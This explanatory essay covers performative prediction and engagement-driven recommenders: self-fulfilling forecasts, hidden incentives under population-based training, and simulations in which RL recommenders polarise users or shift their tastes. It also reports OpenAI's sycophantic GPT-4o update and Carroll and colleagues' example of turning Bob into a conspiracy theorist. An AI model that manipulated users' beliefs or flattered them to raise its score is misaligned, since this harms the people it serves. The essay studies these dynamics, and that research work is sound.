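Announcing that the concert will certainly sell out adds 0.04 to the website's expected penalty because the stated probability is wrong, but subtracts 0.08 because the fans have become more predictable. The logarithmic rule leads to a milder exaggeration because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who was certain and wrong. Under that rule, the best report is about 82%, which raises the true probability to about 71%.

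In the bank run example, the outcome is worse if the newspaper does not have to report honestly. Under the response to forecasts that Oesterheld and colleagues assume, announcing that a run is certain makes one 94.6% likely. This report has an expected squared error of 0.054, lower than any other, so calm and panic no longer tie and the newspaper scores best by predicting panic.

When a forecast has little influence on the outcome, the website gains little by departing from the honest report. If a report of r made the true probability of a sell-out 0.54 + 0.1r, the honest report would still be 60%. The optimal report would be 61.25%, but it would reduce the website's expected error by only about 0.0001. Perdomo and colleagues show the general pattern with a biased coin. If the true probability changes by ε for each unit change in the report, and is μ away from one half when the report is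 one half, then the honest report is μ/(1 − ε) away from one half and the optimal report is μ/(1 − 2ε) away. The two are close when ε is small, but as ε approaches 0.5 the optimal report moves to 0 or 1.

### How often does dishonesty pay, and how much?

The concert example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the relationship between reports and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, then with probability one, no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report. For squared error, this follows from the two terms of the penalty. Near an honest report, a small exaggeration adds only the square of a small number to one term, while the other, the uncertainty of the event, changes in proportion to the exaggeration. Honesty can therefore be optimal only if the uncertainty happens not to change with the report at that exact point.

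They also show that, for yes-or-no questions scored by squared error, the best report differs from the true probability by at most half the slope, where the slope is the largest change in probability per unit change in the report. The concert has a slope of 0.5, so the gap can't exceed 0.25, and it is 0.2. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average gap was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true distributions. These results describe a toy model, since nobody knows how strongly people respond to most real forecasts.

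A different scoring rule can reduce the problem. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential rules under which every optimal report is as close to honest as the designer likes. But these rules penalize errors very unevenly. To keep the concert forecast within one percentage point of the truth, their rule would have to penalize a small error near two-thirds about 65 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. A system trained on such a rule might be poor at forecasting events with an even chance. They prove that any rule offering this guarantee has the same defect.

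With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. The exponential rules keep the newspaper's forecast close to the truth, but they do not remove the preference between fixed points, so they still reward the newspaper for whichever extreme outcome scores better.

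### Stable forecasts are honest, but honesty may not help

A forecaster has no incentive to lie if it looks for a stable forecast instead of the optimal one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is honest. The forecaster treats the probability as fixed while choosing its report, so it gets no credit for changing the probability.

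Ordinary retraining can reach such a forecast. If the website starts by reporting 0%, the sell-out probability is 30%. After retraining, it reports 30%, which raises the probability to 45%. The next reports are 45% and 52.5%, and later ones continue towards 60%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the population does not react too sharply to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

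An accurate forecast can help cause an outcome that people would rather avoid. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that starts by predicting a 59% chance of a run and retrains repeatedly will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 61% will climb to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the second newspaper has helped make a bank run likely, even though nothing in its training favoured that outcome.

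In some situations, no forecast can match the risk that results from it. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the system predicts 90%, these patients get the extra care and their risk falls to 20%. If it predicts 20%, they don't get it and their risk is 90%, so a system that retrains on the results will keep switching between the two predictions. If it somehow learned to minimize its expected squared error, it would predict exactly 70%. The patients would then get no extra care, nine in ten would die, and the expected squared error would be 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any prediction high enough to get them the extra care. Hudson shows that trying to fix this by asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care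 creates a new incentive to mislead.

The hospital's forecasts are self-negating, since a high predicted risk leads people to reduce the risk. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a milder case using German labour-market records. An employment office predicts who will be out of work for a long time and offers those people training, which helps them find jobs if it works. The more the office changes people's prospects in this way, the weaker the guarantee that what its model learned from a sample will hold for everyone else. An office that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason not to offer the training.

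### Predict-O-Matic

These results show what would score well, but not whether a machine built to predict would ever take its own influence into account. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds such a machine and trains it to reduce its prediction error. An intern worries that if the machine predicts that stocks will rise, they will rise, so several different predictions could each come true and the machine would somehow have to choose one. A mathematician answers that the training only moves the machine's outputs towards what people later observed, so the outputs might cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the process to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expected, but the story doesn't show that any of the three is right.

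In reply, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that the machine need not model its own influence. Its model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic that makes good predictions, but treat it like any other object. Maxwell compares the machine with a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for something to write that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell sees no reason to expect a predictor to take this additional step unless someone builds it in.

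Maxwell is right about a system that learns from a fixed set of past cases, because its predictions cannot alter those cases. In the comments on his post, Lukas Finnveden objects that this no longer holds if the machine predicts the future and training then scores it on what happened. Versions of the machine that made self-fulfilling predictions would have lower error, so training would tend to select them. Maxwell answers that this sounds more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind. They mostly disagree about which machine they are discussing. Whether training would reach a performative optimum depends on details such as whether it selects among competing models.

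A predictor can also drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the same post, describes a predictor that estimates how often outcome A occurs, assumes that its forecasts have no effect, and announces A or B at random with probabilities set by its estimate. B always happens when the predictor announces it, but A happens only 99% of the time when announced. B therefore occurs slightly more often than the predictor estimated, so its estimate gradually shifts towards B until it always predicts B, the more reliably self-fulfilling forecast.

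In Demski's more human version, someone often asks the machine what he is going to do and tends to do what it says. This makes his behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next predictions make him more regular still. Both examples are thought experiments that assume a convenient form of influence, but they show that a predictor isn't necessarily harmless just because it doesn't model its own influence.

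### Accurate medical models that harm patients

In a simpler example from medicine, nothing searches for a fixed point and the model may never be retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so these are the patients it would have helped.

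Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, when everyone got radiotherapy, six-month survival was 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. After the hospital adopts the model, it stops treating the fast-growing tumours, and survival in that group falls to 20%. Treatment and survival in the other group stay the same. How well a model separates patients is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better because the patients it marked as poor prospects are now dying sooner.

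van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations they find harmful models of this kind without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rises by more than 0.1. The reverse also happens. If doctors start giving an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it because it was working.

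In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal the change. It tests whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival actually survive. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The usual response is to update the model to predict 20%. The hospital would then go on withholding treatment, and the prediction would be correct. The updated model's predictions would be honest and performatively stable, but using them would still harm the same group of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no difference to outcomes and is therefore useless for deciding treatment.

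King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that the distinctive problem with such predictions is that they produce no error signal. When a forecast comes true, neither people nor software has an obvious reason to look for a mistake. For example, police departments may send extra patrols wherever a system predicts crime. The patrols record crime that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so the prediction comes true in the records even if the number of offences hasn't changed. The hospital has a similar problem if it looks only at the model's accuracy. To discover the harm, it would have to compare survival rates under the old and new policies, preferably in a randomised trial.

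## When does training actually find the strategy of changing people?

Supervised training, in which a system learns to match recorded answers, does not reward a forecast for its effect on later data. The system predicts an outcome that is already on record. The training program measures the error and adjusts the system's internal numbers slightly in a way that would have reduced it, treating the outcome as fixed. If a news site's recommender shows a story that makes a reader more predictable next month, the training program treats next month's smaller errors as new cases and does not link them to the story.

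The concert website from the previous section shows what this leaves out. A report of r makes the true probability of a sell-out q = 0.3 + 0.5r, and the expected squared error changes with the report at a rate of

2(r − q) + 0.5(1 − 2r)

The first term is the change in error if the fans don't react, and the second is the change caused by their reaction. Supervised training uses only the first term, which is zero at the honest report of 0.6, so training settles there. The two terms sum to −0.1 at every value of r, so a procedure that used both would keep raising the report until it reached 1.

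Some researchers include the second term on purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews methods such as "performative gradient descent", which estimate how people will respond to a model and optimise the model with that response included. People could also introduce the second term without intending to, which is more worrying.

### Two tests of hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tests whether changing the training procedure, but not the objective, can expose a previously hidden incentive. A shift in a system's data is auto-induced if the system itself causes it. A crash predictor trained in summer will encounter different data on snowy winter roads, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor doesn't affect the weather. Auto-induced shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. The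 tests look for learners that exploit a shift their designers wanted them to ignore.

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, y₁ will be zero on the next step instead of having variance σ². Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on y₂ and removes σ² from the next step's error on y₁, so it lowers the total error whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected total error of 2 per step, and one that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5 has about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5 for y₂.

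Krueger, Maharaj and Leike compared plain learners with learners under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it scores them all, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training is the inner loop, and the selection among learners is the outer loop. Many outer loops only choose settings, but this one also copies the learners' internal numbers, so it can directly preserve a learner that has stumbled on a useful way to exert influence.

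The second test uses reinforcement learning and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances. A recommender would have to do the same to change its readers, if changing them took time.

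Learners trained without population-based training passed both tests almost always. With it, many failed, even though the objective was the same. Larger populations failed more often because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying. Shorter intervals between copying steps also led to more failures because they give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

Learners failed even when the interval was a single step. This is surprising because the outer loop then scores only one round and can't add up rewards over time. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike suggest that the outer loop selects on a correlation instead. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it is probably getting 0, while a habitual defector is getting −1/2. The outer loop therefore keeps the cooperator without representing future rewards.

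They checked this explanation with two control experiments. In one, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over the last T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than one, as expected if a longer horizon is the sole cause. In the other, they removed the outer loop and used simple Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the agent's previous move were independent of its current one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent tends to repeat its moves. Whenever defecting has the higher average, the agent defects several times running and earns −1/2 for every defection after the first, which lowers the average again. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

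The Q-learning result is more fragile than that figure suggests. Ten runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included those five. The researchers also had to start the agent in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of having been punished for defecting, and without a start like this it always learned to defect. Still, the failures persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, so setting a system to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

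### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. Each learner acts once in a copy and then moves to the next, so the consequences of its action affect the learner that replaces it. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop scores the learners. A cooperator then improves a competing learner's score instead of its own, so selection no longer favours cooperators.

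In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling into mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news site

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike then built a crude news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a reader, with loyal types more likely to turn up. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what the reader will click and puts an article in the top position. Two things then change. If x is the reader's type and y the type of article shown, the type's loyalty g and its interest W in such articles follow

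g(x) ← g(x) + 0.03 × W(x, y)

W(x, y) ← W(x, y) + 0.003

after which the program rescales the type's interests so that their overall size stays constant. Readers come back more if they like the top story, and seeing any kind of story makes them like that kind more. Usually a single type of reader made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. In the version with population-based training, the outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. Accuracy improved faster than without it, but the mix of readers and their interests also shifted faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. Because greater accuracy alone might shift a recommender's audience, the researchers also compared the two versions at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below 60%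 accuracy and more above it. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

The researchers stress that drift alone proves nothing, because the equations guarantee it. They found that an outer loop can increase the drift, but this finding is less secure than the results of the two small tests. In this simulation a narrower audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a product of drift, and comparing learners at equal accuracy doesn't fully separate the two. The pattern also held only when the site started with a roughly even mix of readers and loyalty changed faster than interests.

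Context swapping made little difference to drift here under population-based training, and without population-based training it mostly hampered learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the site grow apart and swapping moves a recommender that has adapted to one audience to a different one. That is plausible, but it leaves their explanation of the extra drift without its best check. If swapping had eliminated the extra drift, as it eliminated cooperation in the game, there would be much stronger evidence that the outer loop was rewarding recommenders for changing their readers.

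### Other ways in

Hudson thinks there are four ways a predictor could come to exploit its own influence without anyone deliberately training it to. One is an outer loop, which could be a selection pressure like population-based training, or economic competition between systems. Another is search. A model might consider several possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either because engineers built it that way or because it learned to. Maxwell doubted that a predictor would take this extra step unprompted.

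Generalisation is the least obvious route. On historical data, a model that outputs its best estimate and a model that outputs whatever will score best give the same answers, because a forecast can't change the past, so training doesn't favour either one. Their answers diverge only once people start reading the forecasts, and training may be over by then. Hudson's remaining route is that developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating, and the argument about the missing term wouldn't apply to those models.

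Hudson simulates what can happen once the missing term is present, using eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A model forecasts the result of each action, and a simulated decision-maker tends to choose the action with the best forecast. Hudson deliberately included the forecast's effect on that choice in the training. Forecasts became very accurate for the chosen action, but accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because, when the forecast for an action was bad, the model could score better by steering the decision-maker away from that action than by correcting the forecast. Because Hudson built this influence into the training, the simulation doesn't show how often any of the four routes would lead to it by accident.

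### Do companies run outer loops?

Engineers who retrain a model on fresh data every week are not necessarily running an outer loop, because each round fits the model to the data without accounting for the model's effect on it. Fybish and Susnjak report that repeated retraining may even settle on a model that maximises the error it is supposed to minimise, which is not what a system skilled at exploiting its influence would do. Retraining can still change what people do, as in Demski's example of the man who does what the machine predicts, but it doesn't select for versions that change people usefully. That selection happens only if a person or program compares versions after they have affected people and keeps the better one.

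Carroll and colleagues suggest that training, retraining and tuning might together push systems optimised for short-term measures towards long-term manipulation. They cite the work on hidden incentives and present this as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed. In a separate 2022 paper on preference shifts, they make the more modest point that anyone who chooses which recommender to deploy is also implicitly choosing how it will affect its users' minds.

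The most common way to choose between versions of a product is an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions to randomly selected groups of users and compares the results. This can reward a version for changing people only if each group stays with its version long enough for the change to affect the score. A two-day test of clicks would miss a change in taste that takes a month. If a company reassigned its users every morning, it would be doing something close to context swapping, because users whom one version had made easier to please could then raise the other version's score.

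Long tests can be unreliable too. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses a model in which better recommendations always gain users in the long run, and finds that an A/B test can still favour the wrong algorithm. During the experiment, recommendation quality and the rate at which users leave can favour different algorithms. An outer loop built on such tests might miss a profitable way of changing people, or favour a version for reasons unrelated to its effect on them.

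YouTube has the closest real counterpart to the outer loop in the simulations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system already in production there, in which language models propose changes to the recommender, write the code and run the experiments. They set the problem out in two levels:

θ*(Φ) = argmin over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = argmax over Φ of M(θ*(Φ))

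On the lower level, training finds the internal numbers θ that minimise a proxy loss L on logged data D. On the upper level, the system searches for the configuration Φ whose trained model does best on M, the delayed business metrics measured on live users. The configuration includes the definition of the reward, so the upper level can change what the recommender is trained to optimise. The search for a configuration has two stages. One agent screens candidates on proxy measures that are easy to compute, and another picks the most promising to test on live users. *RecHarness* (2026), a paper on a similar system, calls these stages an inner and an outer loop.

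In one of YouTube's experiments, the system adjusted four settings of the reward using only live results, with no offline score. In two weeks it found a combination that raised the two main metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%. Engineers had tried for months without improving both. The whole system runs roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that also measures success by live A/B results. It reports that the system turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561%.

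Outer loops that select on people's later behaviour therefore exist, and automation has made them faster. The claim that they find ways of changing people still rests on analogy. Wang and colleagues don't report whether anyone's tastes shifted, and the gains could come entirely from better recommendations. Several of the improvements they list are mundane, such as a different optimiser. Selection is also probably weaker than in the simulations, because feedback from live users is sparse, delayed and noisy, guardrails can rule a candidate out, and engineers still review the results.

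Companies choose between chatbots in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI produced many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one candidate, called HH internally, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

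OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that positive signals from test users decided the launch, but it traces the flattery to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The inner loop of training probably produced the behaviour, and the outer loop of launch decisions, which might have caught it, let it through. This is good evidence that selecting on people's reactions can favour a model its makers later regret, but weaker evidence that selection favours models that change people, since a flattering chatbot could win return visits from users who always liked flattery. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, plays down time spent and clicks but confirms that the company still tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product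 is useful.

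## What does a recommender rewarded for engagement learn to do to its users?

A recommender rewarded for clicks or watch time can earn more reward by changing its users' tastes, but whether it learns to do so as a strategy depends on how far into the future its training counts rewards. Unlike a forecaster scored on accuracy, it benefits from making people more predictable only if they also click or watch more. Theory and simulation can show what it would learn, given an assumption about how people respond to what they see.

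Engineers often train a recommender to predict how likely a user is to click on each item now, and then show her the items at the top of the list. According to *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a way of moving such systems to reinforcement learning, this works well in the short term but can make recommendations repetitive and narrow, because it disregards how long people stay. Under reinforcement learning, the system tries to maximise

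E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r_t is 1 if the user clicks at step t and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ sets how much later clicks count. If γ is 0, only the next click matters. If γ is 0.999, a click 30 steps away is worth 97% as much as one now. Engineers want the system to notice that variety keeps people around, but the same formula gives it credit for any change in the user that leads to more clicks later.

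### Drift without planning

A recommender can shift users' tastes a long way without planning ahead. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simple feedback rule for opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule pushes users just above 0.5 towards 1 and those just below it towards 0. If each recommendation closed a tenth of the remaining gap, ten of them would take one user from 0.51 to 0.83 and another from 0.49 to 0.17. Occasionally showing people random content weakens this feedback, but probably also reduces engagement.

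*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls a feedback loop degenerate if it moves a user's interests arbitrarily far from where they began. If μ_t is the list of her interests at step t, the loop is weakly degenerate when the distance ‖μ_t − μ₀‖ has no upper limit over time, and strongly degenerate when that distance tends to infinity. The paper proves that when a site keeps showing someone the same kind of item, weak degeneracy requires roughly that her interest always has some chance of rising when it is high and some chance of falling when it is low. Its conditions for strong degeneracy add that, on average, high interest rises further and low interest falls further. A reader who got bored of recipes after seeing enough of them would not meet those conditions.

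They also simulated a user who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. Clicking on an item changed her interest in it by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring it changed her interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Even a recommender that picked items at random shifted her interests, though slowly. Two standard learning algorithms shifted them faster. A recommender called the Oracle, which had exact data on her current interests and showed her the five strongest, was faster still. The fastest was the Optimal Oracle, which picked the five items that clicking reinforced most, regardless of her current interests.

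The Oracle gives the user what she already likes and changes her as a side effect, while the Optimal Oracle chooses items for their effect on her. Jiang and colleagues say the Optimal Oracle also maximises long-term engagement. That claim seems too strong, since the Optimal Oracle lowers her interest in some items. When new items arrived at a steady rate, the random recommender and the two learning algorithms stopped causing runaway drift, but both oracles still caused it.

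*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, 2023) reports a similar result from a simulation closer to a real news site. The simulation used 40,000 annotated articles, and the recommender rapidly exposed users to more extreme content as it evolved. This drift could increase clicks. In the one-user model in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), recommendations make opinions more extreme under most settings, and they also get more clicks from people with extreme opinions. A system that planned ahead would therefore have an incentive to cause the drift.

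### What counts as user tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines when a recommender would change people's opinions to get more clicks. In the paper's model, the recommender has a record of past recommendations and clicks, but the user's interests are hidden. Two students might click on the same three articles about university politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely than he is to click on an article about federal politics.

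They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can affect these hidden interests and would expect more reward from doing so. A system "exploits" user tampering if there is at least one state s in which

π(s) ≠ π′(s)

where π is the policy it learned, meaning its rule for choosing recommendations, and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The Oracle passes this test, because it would show the five strongest interests in either world. The Optimal Oracle fails it, because in the second world there would be no reinforcement to rank items by.

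Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that changes its users is changing part of its environment, not tampering with its reward function. Users' clicks determine the reward, but the reward function is the rule that a click is worth a point, and the recommender doesn't change that rule. Changing a user's interests changes how likely each recommendation is to produce a click.

This classification affects which remedies could work. Several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with doesn't affect what the system observes next. A recommender violates that assumption because it infers people's interests from their clicks. The objective Everitt and colleagues suggested, based on users' original opinions, doesn't need that assumption, but it would serve users badly if they developed new interests on their own.

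### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether a standard algorithm would find the strategy. The site makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and gets one point per click. There are five types of user, with these initial chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
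|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the simulation, showing a left-wing user a right-wing item multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than one, with the chance capped at 0.75. Showing a right-wing user a left-wing item has the same effect on his chance of clicking on right-wing items. Nothing else in the simulation changes users' tastes.

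The agent used Q-learning, this time estimating the total future reward from each action instead of only the immediate reward. Industrial systems mostly use a version with deep neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version because it provably converges to the best policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the best policy in this small world, but weaker evidence about what policy a large commercial system would find.

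With left-wing users, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing items, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items. The users rarely clicked on these, but seeing them strengthened their preference for left-wing items. The agent then showed left-wing items for most of the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user got recommendations that matched her original tastes, since nothing in the simulation could change them. The same three phases appeared with four types of user that were absent from the agent's training.

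The site gets fewer clicks during the polarising phase, but it soon recovers them. Suppose each right-wing item raises a strong left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by 10%. Seven right-wing items then raise that chance from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75. Those seven get 0.7 clicks on average, whereas seven left-wing items would have got 2.8. After that, each left-wing item gets an extra 0.35 clicks on average, so the site makes up the 2.1 lost clicks after six more recommendations.

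A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because their agent settled on the polarising strategy every time they retrained it, even though it could have earned about as much without that strategy.

The comparison is flawed, though, because about three of the crude recommender's ten random items come from the opposing side, so it also polarises users by accident and gains engagement from doing so. A better baseline would never show partisans the opposing source. If that baseline also got nearly as much engagement, it would be fairly good news, because a company could stop polarising users and lose little engagement.

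### How much the polarisation rule matters

The agent's strategy works only because the simulation assumes that opposing content polarises people. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. They acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. In the simulation, each opposing item makes partisans more extreme on average, the effect never fades, and polarised people always click more.

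Under those rules, even a weak effect on a user's interests can make up for showing her an item she is less likely to click. If the agent could identify a strongly left-wing user from the start, opening with a right-wing item would lose it 0.3 of a click. It would recover that loss over the other 29 recommendations if the item raised her interest in left-wing content by 2.6%.

Other models assume that people move towards what they see. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that shows one item at a time to a whole group, whose members prefer items close to their own opinions. The paper compares two versions. The simpler one shows whatever matches the group's current average opinion. The other plans ahead using a perfect model of how opinions spread, and in one example it could shift opinions drastically.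 It gains by moving people's opinions closer together, because a single item can't suit everyone in a divided group.

The more stubborn users are, the less the recommender can move their opinions. In this model, if a user gives half the weight to her initial opinion of 0.6 and half to the feed, the recommender can move her opinion as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.8.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, measure engagement by multiplying the strength of a user's opinion by the strength of the matching recommendation, so strong opinions pay. The system they study also loses points for polarising people, for moving them away from the opinions they would otherwise hold, and for making strong recommendations. For a single user, the objective is well behaved if

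w_P + w_D > w_E² / 4w_X

where w_E is the weight on engagement and w_P, w_D and w_X are the weights on the three penalties, in that order. If w_P and w_D add up to 1 and w_X is 1, the weight on engagement has to stay below 2. When it is too high, opinions in the model can grow without limit, disagreement can widen, or there may be no best policy at all.

In these models, a recommender might learn to provoke partisans, unite a divided audience or make everyone's opinions stronger, depending on how people respond and what earns engagement. Simulations can't show which of these is realistic, but they suggest that a system optimised over many steps will use whatever influence the modeller has given it if doing so raises its score.

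### When turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays

The optimisation horizon is how many future steps a system takes into account. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate its importance with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original self or leaves him there. Bob's rating of each action depends on his state of mind at the time:

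| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original self | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H points. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 points and influencing him earns 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist earns more points when H is 3 or more.

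A system that counted only the next step would leave the original Bob alone. But if he had already become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, it would keep him that way, because another conspiracy theory would earn 100 points and stopping would lose 100.

Carroll and colleagues admit that it may not make sense to add up ratings from two versions of Bob who want opposite things. An engagement objective still combines them in this way, because it counts every click equally, regardless of the user's state of mind.

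They also prove a more general result about a person with two possible states of mind, θ₀ and θ₁. The person starts in θ₀, the system can move them to θ₁, and the change is permanent. There are finitely many situations, and each action has a definite effect. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an unlimited future, s₀ the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the change. Suppose there is a policy π and a positive number ε for which

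r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then, for any long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. In words, if the changed person is worth more per step in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead should make the change. It bears the cost of changing them once but collects the gain at every later step.

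Bob doesn't strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, because doing nothing turns him back, but the reasoning is the same.

The theorem doesn't specify how far ahead the system must look. If a site lost six clicks by changing a reader and then gained one extra click per thousand recommendations, the system would have to look more than 6,000 recommendations ahead. Many readers would have left by then, and the system might never detect such a small gain.

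### When the short-sighted system does the harm

Shortening the horizon would protect the original Bob, but it makes clickbait more attractive. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more engagement now but disillusions the user, so she engages less afterwards. Suppose a trusting reader clicks on 80% of clickbait and 60% of ordinary news. After one piece of clickbait, she loses trust and clicks on only 20% of clickbait and 30% of news until a piece of news restores her trust.

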